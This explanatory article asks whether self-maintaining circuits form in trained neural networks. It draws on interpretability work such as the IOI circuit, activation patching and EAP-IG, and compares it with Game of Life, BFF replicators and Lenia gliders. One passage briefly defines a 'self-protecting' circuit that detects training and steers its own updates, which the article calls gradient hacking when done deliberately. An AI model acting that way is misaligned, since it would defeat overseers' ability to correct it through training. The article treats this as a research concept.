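# Whether stable, self-maintaining circuits form inside trained neural networks, and whether they can be detected

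## What a circuit is and what it would mean for one to maintain itself

In an artificial neural network, a circuit is a small part of the computational graph (the map of which calculations feed into which) that accounts for a given behaviour, such as detecting a curve in a photograph or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuits form without anyone designing them, as training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and some then last for the rest of training. The usual explanation is that they last because they are useful. But part of a network might also persist because of something it does itself, as certain patterns do in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules.

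### Weights, activations and the loss

A neural network is a calculation made up of many simple steps, each done by a neuron. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is passed to neurons in later layers. Activations depend on the input, while the weights change only during training.

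Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network did on some examples. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually follows. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

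new w = w − η × (gradient of the loss for w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is a noisy estimate.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. The gradient for a single weight is the activation that enters through the weight multiplied by an error signal that comes back from later layers. If either factor is zero, the weight does not move. All the error signals in the network derive from the same loss.

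Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (gradient of the loss for w)

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.01% per step, so about 37% of it is left after 10,000 steps. Weight decay therefore tends to shrink any structure that the gradient doesn't maintain.

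Researchers track circuits over time by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 154 checkpoints each. The first eleven were saved within the first 512 steps, and the rest every thousand steps up to step 143,000. If a circuit vanished and came back between two of the later checkpoints, comparing them would not reveal it.

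### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what runs through the stack as a residual stream. It is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added so far. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of one layer on the stream h as:

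h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads. A head moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight each position in the text should have for the current one, then copies over a mixture of what the stream holds at those positions. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block contains ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. Roughly, according to Barez and colleagues, heads route information, while MLP blocks transform it and often supply stored facts. Circuits consist of heads, MLP blocks and neurons.

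### Circuits, from *Zoom In* onwards

The current idea of a circuit comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* makes three claims, all labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons, often just one neuron) that typically responds to some property of the input, such as a floppy ear. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

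Their standard example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron in its own orientation. The weights that link a simpler curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve, while detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. Olah and colleagues read the algorithm from these weights and tested their reading by setting all the weights by hand to match it. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so whether a neuron survives is a separate question from whether a particular function does.

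Work on language models has added a causal test. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model must continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should give *Mary* a higher probability than *John*. They run the model on this sentence but replace all activations outside the candidate circuit with those from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If *Mary* still gets the higher probability, the circuit is faithful. They accepted the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, which often contained less than 5% of the model's connections. Researchers also use ablation, a related operation in which they switch a component off, or replace its output, to see what changes.

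The definition of a circuit is still loose. Nanda calls the term fuzzy and poorly defined in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Even the mathematical treatment in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves the user to decide whether the graph's nodes are neurons, heads or something else. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness.

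This looseness matters for self-maintenance because a claim that a circuit maintains itself must specify what counts as the same circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads performing a job can change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. This replacement of components, or turnover, ends the circuit if we define it by its particular heads, but not if we define it by its algorithm.

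Universality is also relevant, though less directly. Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that their evidence for it was only anecdotal. By 2026, Barez and colleagues judge that there is support for a weak form, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms. They find less support for the strong form, in which the internal representations also converge, and note that the similarity measures used to support it have proved fragile. If a circuit appears in every training run, the most likely cause is something the runs share, such as the data, the loss or the architecture. A circuit that survived because of its own head start might well appear in one run and not the next. This is only weak evidence, since the same circuit could get a head start in every run.

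### Training and inference

Circuits can persist on two timescales. During training, the weights change over many thousands of steps, and a circuit persists if the weights keep implementing it. During inference, when people use the finished model, the weights are fixed and only activations change, from layer to layer within one forward pass (a single run from input to output) and from token to token as the model's output is fed back in as input.

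Weights are fixed during inference, so a circuit can only maintain or recover a pattern of activity. If someone ablates a head and later components compensate for the loss in the same forward pass, that is self-repair, but we can't infer from it whether the head would re-form in training.

On this timescale too, a signal may persist without any upkeep, for example from layer 5 to layer 40. Elhage and colleagues observe that information a layer has added to the residual stream stays there unless another layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information by adding the negative of what is already there.

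### Four ways to last through training

A circuit is *loss-supported* if it lasts because removing it would raise the training loss. The circuit that favours *Mary* is an example, since a model without it would predict names worse and gradient descent would push the weights back towards it.

A structure is *inert* if it lasts because no gradient changes it. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input sum is negative on every training example always outputs zero during training, so backpropagation gives its weights a gradient of zero. The weights then stay the same unless weight decay is used, which shrinks them.

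A circuit is *self-reinforcing* if its current strength speeds its own growth or removes the error signal that competing circuits need to develop. Suppose two pathways could do the same job, and each passes its signal through two weights in a row. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight in that pathway, so the pathway that starts out stronger grows faster and may eliminate the error before the other has developed.

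Finally, a *self-protecting* circuit would influence the weight updates so that it survives even though the loss would be lower without it. For example, a circuit might detect training and change the model's answers so that the resulting updates leave the circuit intact. If the model did this deliberately, it would be gradient hacking.

A structure is *self-maintaining* if its own presence or activity causes the changes that preserve or restore it. The term covers self-reinforcing and self-protecting circuits but not inert ones, because in their case no change takes place.

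In a sense, a loss-supported circuit also maintains itself through what it does, but whether its function helps it persist depends on the loss and the data. If the data changes so that the function no longer lowers the loss, the gradient that used to preserve the circuit may start to dismantle it. The line between loss-supported and self-maintaining is harder to draw for self-reinforcing circuits, since the gradient that makes them grow also comes from the loss. Their strength affects which of several workable solutions the network learns, and how fast, but they still have to be useful.

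### Why stability proves little

Suppose gradient descent has settled at a strict local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss, and something then moves one weight by a small amount δ. In the simplest case, the loss rises by ½hδ², where h is the curvature. The gradient is then hδ, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η leaves a displacement of (1 − ηh)δ. As long as ηh is between 0 and 2, the displacement shrinks at every step and the weight returns to its original value.

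Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, uses the function 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², whose only minimum is at zero. At a learning rate of 0.4, each step of gradient descent shrinks a displacement in x₁ to 92% of its size. It shrinks one in x₂ to 60% and flips its sign, so both decay toward zero. This system is just two numbers and contains no circuit, yet it recovers from a disturbance because gradient descent on the loss moves both numbers back to the minimum.

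It is just as unremarkable for parameters to stay put, because the gradient approaches zero near a local minimum. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains that it may take noise to move a parameter out of such a minimum.

Large networks are more complicated because their minima are generally not strict. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so no gradient pulls a rotated model back. Whether a circuit has "returned" should therefore be judged by its function rather than by the exact values of the weights.

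In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five small language models from different training runs at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. They called a neuron universal if its activations correlated with those of some neuron in another model well above a random baseline. About 5% of neurons met this criterion, and over 80% of those were still universal at later checkpoints, rising to over 90% in the last two layers. Ablating universal neurons raised the loss much more than ablating others did. This is good evidence of lasting structure, but the ablation result suggests that the structure persists because it reduces the loss. Nandan and colleagues did not disturb the neurons and then resume training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the neurons would have recovered.

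### Three questions for any candidate

Does it last? Does it return after a disturbance? Does it last beyond what the loss rewards? Checkpoints can answer the first. For the second, one has to damage the circuit's weights and train further. The third calls for a situation in which the loss no longer favours the circuit, for instance after a change in the training data. The four mechanisms should give different answers:

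| | Does it last? | Does it return after a disturbance? | Does it last beyond what the loss rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-supported | Yes, while it is useful | Yes, if the disturbance is small | No |
| Inert | Yes, unless weight decay erodes it | No | Yes, because nothing acts on it |
| Self-reinforcing | Yes, once it is ahead of its rivals | Yes, if it is still ahead afterwards | Only in part: it can shut out an equally good rival, but its function must still pay |
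| Self-protecting | Yes | Possibly, if it can still steer the updates | Yes, at a cost in loss |

The third question matters most, and it is easy to answer wrongly. A circuit lasts beyond what the loss rewards only if there is an open path of decreasing loss to its removal and training, given enough steps, still fails to take it. The existence of a better network without the circuit isn't enough, because gradient descent only follows slopes it can reach from the current weights. A clumsy circuit may survive simply because every path to a better network begins by raising the loss.

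## Self-maintaining patterns under local rules, and how network weights differ

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a cellular automaton. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe such a system as a regular grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states. All cells update at the same moment, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its neighbours. In Life, a cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The complete rule is short:

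- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. With any other number, it dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. With any other number, it stays dead.

### The block and the glider

The simplest lasting pattern is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells. Each live cell touches the other three, so all four survive. Each dead cell around the square touches at most two of them, so no new cell is born. The block stays as it is unless something else on the grid reaches it.

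If one of the block's four cells is deleted, each of the remaining three still touches the other two and survives. The deleted cell touches all three, so it becomes live in the next step. No other dead cell touches more than two live cells, so the block is whole again after one step. It is self-maintaining because the surviving cells cause the birth that restores it.

This repair has narrow limits. If two cells go missing, the other two have only one live neighbour each and die. Adding a live cell against one side of the block also destroys it, leaving no live cells after four steps.

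The glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels. Here it is at one step (left) and at the next (right):

```
. # .        . . .
. . #        # . #
# # #        . # #
. . .        . # .
```

Two cells have died, two have become live and three have survived. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. No cell moves, and after eight steps the glider consists of five entirely different cells. Only its form persists, much as an algorithm in a language model can persist after the attention heads that first carried it out stop doing so.

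Gliders last indefinitely on an empty grid, but they recover poorly from damage. Without its top cell, the glider on the left turns into a ring of six live cells within three steps and never moves again. So even in this simple system, a pattern that lasts when left alone may not recover from a disturbance.

### Programs that copy themselves

Blocks and gliders often form from random starting grids. The R-pentomino, a starting pattern of only five cells, changes for 1,103 steps and releases six gliders before it settles.

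Experiments of this kind are older than Life. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) recounts and partly replicates work that Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953. He filled a line of cells with whole numbers. Each number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If a copy landed where another number had just been, that number determined where a further copy would go. Some numbers formed groups that spread together, and some of these groups restored themselves after damage.

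*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment that used computer programs instead of numbers. The experiment started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language, BFF, has ten instructions that move two pointers along a tape, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, add or subtract one, and repeat a stretch of code. The other byte values do nothing when run.

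In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random. It joins each pair into one 128-byte tape, runs the tape for a limited time, then splits it and returns both halves to the soup. Since instructions and data share the tape, a program can overwrite its partner or itself. The programs are not scored, and none is added or removed.

A program that happens to contain a working copy loop writes itself over its partner. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this like a chemical reaction, with S for the self-replicator and F for the "food" it overwrites:

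S + F → 2S

Searching for exact copies can miss replicators, which may copy only part of their tape or place the copy at an offset. The researchers therefore measured the soup as a whole, using what they call high-order entropy. This is the variety of individual bytes minus the information per byte left after compression. Random bytes are varied but barely compress, so the difference is close to zero. A soup full of copies of one program may be just as varied byte by byte, but it compresses very well, so the difference is large.

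As a second check, every byte carried a label that was copied along with it. The soup started with about 8 million distinct labels. If no replicator took over, the number gradually fell to about 3 million. During a takeover it dropped suddenly and a few labels came to dominate, which made it possible to trace the first replicator in one run back to a single tape.

Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The default setup randomly changed bytes at a low rate. With these mutations switched off and a fixed sequence of pairings, takeovers were slightly more common, at about 50%. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover in the first 128 epochs, so replicators present from the start can't explain most of the result. When the researchers planted one handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A single replicator is fragile because half the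 time it ends up on the right-hand side of the tape, where its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. Once a replicator has many copies, it is hard to eliminate because the surviving copies overwrite whatever replaces the others.

Takeovers depended heavily on the language. Replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs in a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, but took over none in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote SUBLEQ replicators by hand, and these often took over when planted, but the shortest was 60 bytes long. Even in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, none arose spontaneously.

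A system may therefore allow self-copying patterns without producing them. Cotler and colleagues prove the stronger result that a system can run any computation and still not allow such patterns. Their automaton contains moving heads that can each carry out any computation, but a head halts when it comes near another or enters a cell that another has marked. Information can't pass between heads, and no pattern can multiply in the sense they define. They built the automaton to make this point, so it is weak evidence about typical systems. But it rules out the argument that neural networks must contain self-replicating structures because they can compute so much.

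### Finding a replicator and spreading it

The 2024 experiment detected replicators only after they had taken over, which left open how hard it is to find the first one. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes two of the original researchers, tests for replicators directly. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations on several separate tapes. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions are preserved consistently.

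Using this test, they compared the soup with simply drawing programs at random. Uniform drawing gave every byte value the same chance, while other versions made instructions more common:

| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Uniform random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
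| Each byte an instruction half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so the last version uses knowledge of how replicators work. The coin flip between instructions and other bytes needs little such knowledge, and it is ten times faster than the soup. The soup is still about six times faster than uniform drawing, but the coin flip result weakens the 2024 suggestion that interaction is an especially good way to find replicators.

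Replicators can take over only if programs interact. Programs that never meet can't overwrite each other, so a replicator found by random drawing stays alone. Knierim and colleagues also limited how many successive stages of copying could join stretches of code, and cancelled interactions that exceeded the limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed any copying, but they no longer took over. The first replicator may therefore appear largely by luck, while its later abundance results from copying itself, and only that abundance is a case of self-maintenance.

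### Gliders without discrete cells

Life and BFF have discrete states. A cell in Life is live or dead, and a byte in BFF has one of 256 values. Network weights vary almost continuously, so it matters whether self-maintaining patterns need discrete states.

Lenia is a continuous relative of Life. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, identified more than 400 kinds of pattern in it, and described them as resilient. A cell's state A can take any value from 0 to 1, and each step changes it as follows:

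new A = clamp(A + Δt × G(K∗A))

K∗A is a weighted average of the states around the cell, and Δt is the step size. The growth function G lies between −1 and 1, and the clamp cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For *Orbium*, Lenia's best-known glider, the growth function is

G(x) = 2 exp(−(x − 0.15)² / (2 × 0.015²)) − 1

This is positive only when the average x lies between about 0.132 and 0.168, so a cell grows if its surroundings are within that narrow band and shrinks otherwise. The band works like Life's exact neighbour counts, but with smooth edges.

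The clamp is still a hard limit, and one might suspect that the gliders depend on it. Kojima, Yevenko and Ikegami (2025), in *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia*, study a version that has no clamp and takes the form of a differential equation:

∂u/∂t = T(K∗u) − u

Here u is the state at each point, and it moves towards T(K∗u), a target set by the surroundings. A glider that keeps its shape while moving at velocity v is a travelling wave, which must satisfy u − v·∇u − T(K∗u) = 0, where ∇u is the slope of the pattern in space. Gliders of this kind exist, so a pattern can maintain itself without discrete states or hard limits.

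Kojima and colleagues found such patterns by gradient descent, with the squared mismatch in this equation as the loss. At a fixed speed the loss fell to about 0.1, and when the speed could also vary, it fell as low as 0.00001. But many of these patterns later dissolved or spread across the whole grid. A pattern that satisfies the equation would keep its shape if nothing disturbed it, but the loss does not measure what happens after a small disturbance. Gradient descent produced the patterns, but whether they lasted depended on Lenia's own rule.

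In *Continuous Game of Life*, Guillet and Jülicher (2026) tuned the parameters of another system, continuous in both space and time, to produce lifelike patterns with a nucleus and a shell that can glide, divide or disappear. They note that Lenia's gliders often vanish or explode to fill the space when they collide. According to *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia* (2023), noise commonly broke patterns in earlier automata, but versions of Lenia with several interacting grids allow robust ones.

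### Step size and the comparison with gradient descent

Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, found that a smaller time step can destroy a glider, even though it usually makes a simulation more accurate. One Lenia glider, from a rule called *Scutium gravidus*, survives for many steps at a step size of 0.3, but not at 0.2 or 0.99. *Orbium* survives at finer settings, as expected.

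Davis tested gliders in six kinds of system, varying the step size, the spatial resolution and the number format. In the automated tests, a glider counted as surviving if the sum of its cell states stayed within about 30% of its starting value. About half the combinations of glider and rule behaved unexpectedly, often losing the glider when a setting became too fine. At certain settings, four gliders lasted 1,024 steps with 16-bit numbers but not with the more precise 32-bit and 64-bit ones.

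He calls such patterns non-Platonic, because they don't approximate an ideal pattern in a perfectly continuous world. His most mundane explanation is that a coarse step effectively changes the equations into ones that suit the pattern better. The clamp may contribute in some cases, but *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (2024) presents a non-Platonic glider in the version without a clamp.

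In Lenia, the new state is the old state plus a step size times a change. Davis notes that stochastic gradient descent and Adam update a neural network's weights in the same form, with the learning rate as the step size. Adam, a common training method, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v.

Davis tested the idea by building an automaton that updates its cells using Adam's formula, with Lenia's growth function in place of the gradient. It has a glider, which survived a 2,048-step test at step sizes from 0.06 to 0.67 but was unstable outside that range.

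This result shows that Adam's formula doesn't prevent self-maintaining patterns, but not that they form among a network's weights. The automaton has no loss or backpropagation, and each cell still responds only to its surroundings. Near an ordinary minimum, a lower learning rate also makes gradient descent safer. A circuit that disappeared because the learning rate was lowered would be more like Davis's gliders, but he did not look for one.

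### What changes when the cells are weights

Every cell in Life follows the same rule, so a glider works anywhere on the grid and can travel across it. Network weights also share an update formula, but the gradient in it depends on a weight's place in the network. If we copied a circuit's weights to another part of the same layer, they would multiply different inputs and generally compute something else. We can swap two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. But the swap has to happen all at once, so it gives a circuit no obvious way to travel in small steps.

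Davis trained small neural networks to imitate Lenia's growth function and used them as the rules of automata, several of which had gliders. These gliders were patterns in the cells' states, which changed while the networks' weights stayed fixed, so they are closer to attractors in activations than to circuits that survive training.

Distance matters much less in a network than in an automaton. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a change 50 cells away from a block needs at least about 50 steps to disturb it. In a network, every weight's error signal derives from the same loss, which is why some argue that no part of it is shielded from gradient descent.

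A network with two weights shows how this affects repair. Its output is a·x₁ + b·x₂, both inputs equal 1, and the target output is 2. The loss is half the squared error. When a = b = 1, the error is zero and training changes neither weight. Reducing b to 0.6 makes the output 0.4 too low. The gradient is then −0.4 for both weights, so gradient descent raises them by equal amounts until a = 1.2 and b = 0.8. The output is correct again, but b has not returned to 1, and a has changed even though only b was disturbed. A Life block regains the cell it lost, whereas this network regains its correct output with different weights.

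Not every weight responds to every error, though, because each gradient also has the incoming activation as a factor. Two circuits that are active on different inputs may therefore disturb each other very little. Gradients have a kind of locality too, but it depends on which parts of the network are active together, not on how far apart they are.

Small errors can also accumulate in network weights in a way that rounding prevents. Suppose an electronic version of Life represents a live cell by a voltage of 1 and rounds every voltage to 0 or 1 at each step. A cell that slips to 0.9 returns to 1 at the next rounding, so small errors can't build up. A weight that slips from 1 to 0.9 stays there unless a gradient or weight decay moves it. If the loss is flat in that direction, small random changes can add up. For example, 10,000 changes of 0.0001, each equally likely to go up or down, typically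 move a weight by about 0.01. If the loss is curved, the gradient pulls the weight back, but this correction depends on the loss rather than a threshold.

Even this contrast is partly a matter of degree, because computers store weights with limited precision. In the common 16-bit format, the possible values are about 0.001 apart just above 1 and about 0.0005 apart just below it, so if an update would change a weight of exactly 1 by 0.0001, rounding leaves it at 1. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights to avoid losing such updates. But rounding works differently from Life's rule. It can make a weight inert by blocking small changes, but if a larger change takes the weight to 0.9, rounding will not bring it back to 1.

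Network training also has an explicit objective, the loss, and tends to change whatever raises it. Life has no objective, and a block lasts whether or not it does anything useful. The BFF soup has no stated objective either, but space is limited, so programs that overwrite others become common. A BFF program can directly overwrite its neighbour's code, whereas a circuit in an ordinary network can affect weight updates only indirectly, through the activations it passes on and its effect on the error.

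But the objective doesn't fully determine the final weights. In the example with two weights, any pair that adds up to 2 gives zero loss, so the starting point determines whether training ends at 1 and 1 or at 1.2 and 0.8. A head start may similarly determine the outcome for self-reinforcing circuits.

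## How interpretability methods identify a circuit

Every attention head and MLP block in a transformer computes something for every input, so finding a circuit means separating the parts that affect one behaviour from those that are only active during it. Most methods do this by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites part of one run with activations from another. The procedure takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it for non-experts. For the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it could go as follows:

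1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence, and we note its logits for *Mary* and *John*. A logit is the raw score a token gets before the model turns scores into probabilities. The logit for *Mary* minus the logit for *John* is the logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers *Mary*.
2. In the corrupted run, Mary gives the drink instead, so the right answer is *John*. We save all the activations.
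3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean sentence again, but we overwrite the output of one component, such as a single attention head, with its saved output from the corrupted run. Later layers then carry on as usual.

With made-up numbers, the results for two heads might look like this:

| Run | Logit for *Mary* | Logit for *John* | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
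| Corrupted | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 |
| Clean, with head A patched | 13.9 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Clean, with head B patched | 15.0 | 11.6 | 3.4 |

A logit difference of 3.5 makes *Mary* about 33 times as probable as *John*. Patching head A removes 2.1 of the 7 points between the clean and corrupted runs, or 30%, so head A probably belongs to the circuit. Patching head B removes only about 1%. Researchers repeat this patching for every component and average the results over many sentences.

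Patching can also go the other way, copying clean activations into the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising and the version above noising. Noising shows which components the model needs to keep its answer, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it. The two can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If a later component needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

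The choice of corrupted sentence matters just as much, because patching only finds components whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for this task, including these:

| Corrupted sentence | What differs from the clean sentence |
|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The right name and its position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | The right name, but not its position |
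| When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave a drink to | Whether any name occurs twice |

A component that only detects that the text is in English does the same thing in all these runs, so patching it has no effect. Ablating it might still make the answer worse. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because it lets researchers vary one property while keeping the others fixed.

### The circuit that picks the name

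The best-known circuit found in this way is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer is the person who receives something. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

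Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Path patching replaces an activation only for chosen targets, while the rest of the model still receives the original. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which they act on the sentence about John and Mary, the main ones are:

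- *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second *John*. They attend to the first *John* and write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
- *Induction heads* produce a similar signal by another route. A previous-token head first stores information about *John* at the next word, *and*. When *John* comes up again, the induction heads match it with that stored information and attend to *and*.
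- *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for subject, act at the final word, *to*. They pick up the signal from the second *John* and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to *John*.
- *Name movers* also act at the final word. They attend to the remaining name, *Mary*, and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which mostly take effect when the regular ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

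They tested these roles separately. The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check for copying, the researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention back towards the subject, mostly because of information about the position of the first *John* rather than the name itself.

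"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. But all the MLP blocks stayed in place during this test, and the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is ablated. The 26 heads in the circuit therefore show how names move through the model but omit some of the computation the task requires.

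Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit is complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore describes the intact model well, but is less accurate when some of the model's heads are removed.

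Wang and colleagues' account correctly predicted a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink increased how often the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. This is only modest support for the account because, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of the example without knowing the circuit.

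IOI remains a common test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small gets some IOI sentences wrong.

### Scoring every connection at once

Patching takes a lot of compute when researchers test connections as well as components. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and that each needs its own patched run.

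Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects with gradients. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient at the receiving end of the edge:

score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the output of component u on the clean sentence, and a′ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient g is the rate at which a loss L changes with the input of component v. L, which is not the training loss, can be the negative of the logit difference, so that a positive score means corrupting the edge would worsen the model's answer.

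EAP needs much less compute than patching because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. In total, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But a gradient only measures the slope at one point. If L is flat at the clean activation, the score is zero, even if corrupting the edge would move the activation to a region where L is much higher.

Hanna and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, uses the formula

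score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · (1/m) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

where gₖ is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on the blend e′ + (k/m)(e − e′). The vectors e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences, meaning the vectors that first enter the model.

A made-up example with a single number, a, shows the difference between EAP and EAP-IG. Suppose L = 1 − a when a is below 1, and L = 0 otherwise. The clean value of a is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, so corruption raises L from 0 to 1. The slope at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With m = 5, EAP-IG averages the slopes at a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average, −0.4, by the change in a, −2, gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

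Five points were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, but still far less time than tens of thousands of patched runs would take.

The scores then have to be turned into a circuit. Hanna and colleagues start with only the model's output. At each step, they look at every edge that leads into a part already in the circuit, and add the one with the largest absolute score, along with the component it comes from. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the right answer, such as those from negative name movers. When the circuit has reached a chosen number of edges, they delete any dead ends, corrupt every edge outside the circuit and calculate its faithfulness:

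(circuit's score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 3.80 on clean sentences and 0.03 on corrupted ones, in which a third name replaced the second *John*. To reach a target of 85%, a circuit therefore needs a logit difference of about 3.23. Hanna and colleagues built circuits with 30 to 1,000 edges, going up to 2,000 if necessary, and chose the smallest that reached the target.

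EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on six tasks, but it didn't always match real patching. On IOI, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with logit difference as the measure, whereas circuits based on patching quickly passed 0.8. The gap disappeared when the researchers scored edges by their effect on all the model's output probabilities instead of just those of the two names.

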